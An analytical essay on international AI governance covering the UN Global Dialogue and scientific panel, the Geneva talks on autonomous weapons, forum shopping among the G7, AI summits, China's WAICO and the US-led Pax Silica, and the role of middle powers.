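None of the four points mentions a compute threshold, a reporting duty or a limit on the most advanced models. Even the point on human rights has less support than it appears to. Legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the bloc's common text omitted something that at least one leading member cared about. The need for consensus within a group can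 weaken its position before it begins negotiating with others.

The same scholars found very little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI from threatening peace and security. They see the most promise in the theme of access to AI technology, which fits the UN's development work and could produce actual commitments. Many countries want access, and those that could provide it can do so without accepting limits on themselves.

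The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij expects the new co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority subjects. Reaching these will be harder than writing a summary, which the first co-chairs could publish in their own name.

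### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the weapons convention in 2014 and set up a group of government experts two years later. In 2018 the experts agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles were not binding, and campaigners blamed the United States and Russia for blocking anything stronger, according to the Associated Press' *Group*.

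In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). That was just over half of the 128 parties, while consensus required that none of them object.

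Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against the first resolution in committee, arguing that it would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia also had a good reason to care where the subject was discussed, because it had a veto in Geneva but not in the General Assembly.

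According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the second resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The Assembly instead arranged informal consultations, which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025. The sponsors could have outvoted the United States, but a call for negotiations is worth less if a leading military power has already rejected it. They waited until October 2026 to include the call, and 163 states supported it.

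### The decision of 21 November 2026

The review conference ended early on a Saturday after overnight talks. Three of the proposals it considered differed on how long the work should take and whether the rules should be binding.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | One year | Yes |
| Conference president | Two years | Yes |
| United States | Five years | No |
| **Final decision** | Two years | Left open; the experts will make a recommendation |

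The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026), which cites Newsweek. American officials argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. They said a treaty would also create separate rules for the states that ratified it, whereas the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They added that nobody had shown such weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

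The argument about speed has some merit, since treaties are slow to amend, but it fits badly with a request for five more years. The Red Cross disputes the claim about civilians, arguing that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that bullets are not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Russia also maintains that existing law is enough, but diplomats accused it of obstructing the talks in bad faith, while they thought the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian. Their preferences explain the difference fairly well, since the United States wanted guidelines and so had something to gain from a text, while Russia could do without one. The American delegates also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed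 human control of weapons that week, but did not offer to put it in a treaty.

China and Iran said they supported or were open to a new protocol. This is weak evidence of what they want, because a government can safely favour a treaty that it expects Russia to block. Accounts of the European powers' positions conflict. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 puts both among the states arguing for a non-binding agreement. HeadTopics' *USA e Russia bloccano regole vincolanti per armi autonome a Ginevra* reports that France, Germany and Britain proposed leaving the question open, as the conference did.

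The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the experts had worked only on "elements of an instrument", and they must now draft the instrument itself. But they must again work by consensus, so Russia can veto the draft as it could the mandate. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disputes had also kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules.

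### What officials and experts changed

UN officials had their greatest influence on the choice of the panel's members. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly voted on his list as a whole. Ukraine had serious reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against that expert without voting against the other 39, so it abstained. The European Commission has a similar advantage when governments find it hard to amend its proposals, although Guterres was choosing people rather than rules.

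His advisory body deserves less credit for the panel itself. Governments had been negotiating the Compact for months before the experts reported, and Britain had already commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety after its 2023 summit. China and the EU also wanted the panel, so its creation does not meet the first test of independent influence, which requires a result that no powerful government sought.

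The panel could eventually meet the second test, providing information that governments lack, at least for countries with few experts of their own. But its members work from existing research and cannot inspect companies' models, so the US and Chinese governments will probably learn little from them about laboratories in their own countries. The third test, using a body's powers against a government's wishes, does not apply because neither the panel nor the dialogue has such powers.

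In the weapons talks, in den Bosch's text probably helped build support by giving governments something definite to endorse, but it did not persuade those that opposed binding rules. The conference president's proposal had a similar result. Governments accepted its two-year deadline, which they might have reached without him as a compromise between one year and five, but not its binding protocol. In 2023, Guterres asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office, but governments have not even agreed to use the word "negotiate".

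### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

Defenders of the UN process reply that its value lies in who takes part. Most countries had no say in the EU's AI Act or the OECD's principles, while 163 had delegations in Geneva. The choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs moved attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A government that would dismiss a G7 paper might accept a report from scientists whom the Assembly appointed. That is plausible, but there will be no good evidence for it until a government changes its policy because of the panel.

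Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that consensus at the UN can water down AI agreements, a criticism others had made of the Compact. It also doubts that better procedure would help much, because neither the United States nor China will currently accept an enforceable agreement. De Mooij, who supports the dialogue, agrees that universal membership makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Li Yan, a Chinese scholar who regards the UN as the most authoritative platform, also writes in a journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that the slow, consensus-based growth of AI governance is a basic problem.

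The decision rule matters more than the size of the membership. The General Assembly has more members than the weapons convention, yet one of its committees called for negotiations a month before the convention's members failed to agree on them. The convention's main attraction is that its members include all the major military powers, which is also why its text was weaker.

Negotiations can therefore be inclusive and still produce strong wording, as long as the text is not binding. Supporters of binding rules must either wait for Russia or go ahead without it. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions faced the same choice, and in 2008 they adopted a ban in a separate treaty. That treaty has more than 100 parties, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

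## How states choose between forums

The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 could not get a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so they negotiated one elsewhere. Political scientists call it **forum shopping** when a government takes an issue to the body whose members and rules favour its position. Since 2023 the G7, Britain, China and the United States have each started a new forum on AI, and other governments have had to decide which to join.

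### What a government gains and loses by moving

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) traces how governments changed the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. It identifies at least five overlapping sets of agreements, none ranked above the others, and calls the whole a **regime complex**. In 1983 developing countries used their majority in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to declare all plant genes the common heritage of mankind. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the EU wanted stronger patent-like rights for companies, so they took the subject to the trade talks that created the WTO, where they could tie it to access to their markets.

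The kind of forum also affected the wording. Trade negotiators had a deadline and many other subjects to settle, so they used vague language where they disagreed. They let countries protect plant varieties with patents or with some other "effective" system, and promised a review after four years. The specialised agriculture body could wait for its members to agree, and at one point it was largely idle because they had not. AI summits resemble the trade talks in this respect, since the host needs a declaration by the last day.

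*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) explains when governments carry out a threat to move to another forum. A dissatisfied group first fails to change the body it is in. It then needs another body that would serve it better, and must convince the other members that it would move there. If they believe the threat and nobody can veto a concession, the old body usually adapts and the group stays. Rival forums therefore tend to appear when the other members doubt the threat or somebody blocks the concession. Morse and Keohane call a move to an existing body **regime shifting** and the founding of a new one **competitive regime creation**.

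A change of forum may not be permanent. The UN's intellectual property agency, where each country had one vote, lost much of its importance after rich countries moved patent rules to the trade talks. It regained some when the WTO's own negotiations stalled.

Judges in one forum can also challenge decisions made in another. EU countries had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because the UN Security Council had listed him as an associate of al-Qaida. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the regulation that applied the sanctions to him because he had had no chance to defend himself. France and Britain, both permanent members of the Council, had endorsed the sanctions policy, but the Council still created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such listings, and two years later it made her recommendations much harder to overrule. This is strong evidence that a supranational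 court can change what great powers do. The UN has made no binding decision on AI that a court could refuse to apply in the same way.

A government that founds its own forum can keep the group small and leave out the states most likely to object. As host, it usually controls the agenda and the first draft. It can also settle for a softer text that needs no ratification.

Each advantage has a drawback. The UN's scientific panel reported that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A limit on training that left out the United States would therefore miss three-quarters of that capacity, and one that left out both countries would cover only about a tenth of it. When a government makes only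 non-binding commitments, the commitments it receives from others are non-binding too.

### The G7 as a club

The G7 grew out of a summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, France, in 1975. Scholars call cooperation in such small groups **minilateralism**, a term that *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits to the political economist Miles Kahler.

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders started the process that produced their code of conduct for developers that October. Seven governments with similar economies and legal systems, plus the EU, finished in about five months, while the Council of Europe's negotiators needed almost two years from their first draft. Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, then recruited supporters, and in May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, most of which had no part in writing the code.

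The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is close to what Drezner calls "club standards", except that the G7 put little pressure on anyone. Pressure was unnecessary because the code is voluntary and applies to companies, so governments could support it without changing their laws. The G7 could not bring in China, whose companies have stayed out of the OECD-run reporting scheme.

The Hiroshima process also depends on who holds the chair. Ministers updated its reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the summit at Évian, France, the following month did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues point out. France had other priorities, and the AI discussions centred on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. France also invited executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to lunch with the leaders.

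### The AI summits, from safety to development

As host of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain chose the subject, severe risks from the most advanced models, and invited China although some British politicians objected. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before release. The summit therefore served both as a broad forum for a declaration and as a smaller one for practical cooperation.

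| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who did not | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | – | Severe risks from advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU | United States, Britain | Investment, access and sustainability |
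| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | – | Development and access |

The summits' focus changed partly because the hosts changed. France renamed the event the "AI Action Summit", and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, named its summit the "AI Impact Summit" and built it around the needs of developing countries.

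More countries had also joined the talks, and most of the newcomers had no advanced AI companies to regulate. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Organisers who want many governments to sign will tend to move a summit towards what most governments want, even if outside experts are more worried about something else.

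In Paris, Britain objected that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, so no single change to the text would obviously have satisfied both governments.

A year later the United States and China both signed the summit declaration in New Delhi, although Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States still rejected global governance of AI. His position was consistent with signing because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the two countries had moved closer.

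### Shanghai and San Francisco

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, consulting each other extensively and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

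WAICO's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also lists Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal, and describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, although Russia is not usually considered one. A Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and had reason to quote his most favourable remarks. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, which the UN comes closer to offering than WAICO, an organisation of 29 countries. His presence lent WAICO some of the UN's standing,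 but Caixin Global places the organisation outside the UN system, so the General Assembly does not run it.

Under Morse and Keohane's definition, a new body contests an old one only if its rules conflict with the old rules or change them significantly. WAICO does not clearly meet that test yet, since its agreement endorses the UN Charter and China still calls the UN the main channel for AI governance. It would meet the test if, for example, its members adopted their own way of approving models and rejected the UN's. For now, China mostly offers members practical help, such as training. Chatham House argues that China's diplomacy would win little support without capable Chinese models that foreign users can download, modify and run cheaply.

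The American-led group, Pax Silica, deals more with goods than with rules. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. According to *US to deepen minerals supply chain with 8 nations in AI race* (Martin, 2025), Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said he had chosen countries for reasons such as their semiconductor companies and mineral resources. He contrasted this focus on producers with a Biden-era minerals partnership that had more than a dozen core members. Pax Silica had itself grown to 24 signatories by June 2026.

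On 15 November ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also committed to cooperate in enforcing their own controls and to set up working groups, according to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding and allocates no money.

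Chip controls, Washington's main leverage over China, work better if other suppliers cooperate. But the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, was not among the group's first ten signatories. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. Brussels had expressed reservations about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to regulate, according to *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* (Key4biz).

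A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. The description is fair, since the group's founder picked its first members, though China also chose the seat and timing of its own organisation.

### Do middle powers gain from the rivalry?

Two rivals can bid for the same country's support. Suppose a middle power's membership is worth 5 to Washington and 3 to Beijing, and each wants the country to join only its own club. Washington can win by offering slightly more than 3. If Beijing loses interest, Washington can offer almost nothing. The country's gain therefore depends on how much the losing bidder would have offered. If the country can join both clubs, neither rival has to outbid the other.

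Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at a summit in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. Joining both kept Kazakhstan's options open, but neither group appears to have demanded exclusivity, so there is little reason to expect that it gained much in return. Panama may have gained more. It also joined Pax Silica in June, and days later the State Department announced funding for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

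Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that Washington and Beijing cannot reliably check each other's AI systems because outsiders cannot fully inspect how advanced models work. Trust then depends on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, and a capable country with ties to both sides can provide these or translate between them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies three of them.

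- South Korea **delays and hedges**. It sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 but relies on the United States for security, so it avoids committing itself early.
- Singapore **aligns selectively**. It works with different powers on different subjects and offers governance methods that companies and other countries can adopt.
- India practises **normative intermediation**, which means changing how others define the problem. Tran credits its 2023 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, with shifting the AI debate towards development and inclusion.

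Tran traces each case through documents and existing research. She uses network theory to think about a country's position but does not measure it, and she disclaims any direct link between position and leverage. The Korean case comes closest to showing an outcome. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Washington also had its own reason to grant them, since it did not want to push an ally towards Beijing. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

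The Indian case is weaker. Tran needs to show that India changed what other governments wanted, but the G20 had already described AI as a means to "inclusive economic growth" in 2019, under Japan's presidency. India probably gave the theme more prominence, as it did again at the New Delhi summit.

Singapore's experience in November 2026 also counts against the claim. The country signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the Commerce Department announced its new chip rule. The rule covers Singapore as well as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had joined WAICO in July. Signing the American text did not exempt Singapore, although it may have brought less visible benefits.

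In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) looked for influence in regional bodies. They collected 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model sorted the texts by theme, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work and climate.

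The study infers "functional equivalence", meaning that different tools achieve the same result. To prevent biased AI, for instance, APEC suggests testing rules in small pilots, ASEAN asks companies for safeguards, and the African Union wants data that represent Africans. These texts show that the bodies share a concern, but not that their measures reduce bias equally, because the study counts themes and compares wording without tracking any AI system in use. Regional bodies and great powers also overlap, since the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20.

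In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) argues from the same G20 documents that cooperative language can constrain governments later. He found no talk of an AI race in nine years of texts, though he allows that practical collaboration may be limited. Ten days after he published this argument, the United States put it to a hard test by boycotting the G20 summit in Johannesburg.

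Both studies are good evidence that middle powers are active and that their preferences differ from those of Washington and Beijing. To show influence, researchers would need dated drafts in which a great power gave up something it wanted because a middle power insisted, and neither study has such a case.

### Escape or experiment?

Having many forums to choose from can help strong states avoid rules. The United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel while building its own group centered on chips. International law does not generally rank one treaty above another, so a government can rely on whichever suits it. Raustiala and Victor found that governments sometimes deliberately write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another to force a new negotiation, a tactic they call **strategic inconsistency**.

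Small governments probably have the most trouble covering several forums, because they have few officials to send. In the second week of July 2026, the UN dialogue and two other UN-linked meetings on digital technology overlapped in Geneva, and the Shanghai conference opened a week after they ended.

Even a single forum would not have bound the United States or China, since both could have refused to ratify a treaty or blocked consensus. Forum shopping better explains why governments sign so many weak texts than why there is no strong one.

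On a more hopeful reading, the forums are experiments in which governments try something in a small group and others copy it if it works. Some of this has happened. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that Britain commissioned after Bletchley, now co-chairs the UN's panel. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts and officials who met in July 2026 saw different forums converging on the same list of risks, partly because of that report and the panel's. California has also made the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul a legal requirement.

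Reports and company frameworks spread easily because they require little of governments. No forum has tested a limit on AI development, so others have had none to copy. Some experiments may also end before other forums can learn from them. The scientific panel has a three-year term, and the UN dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.
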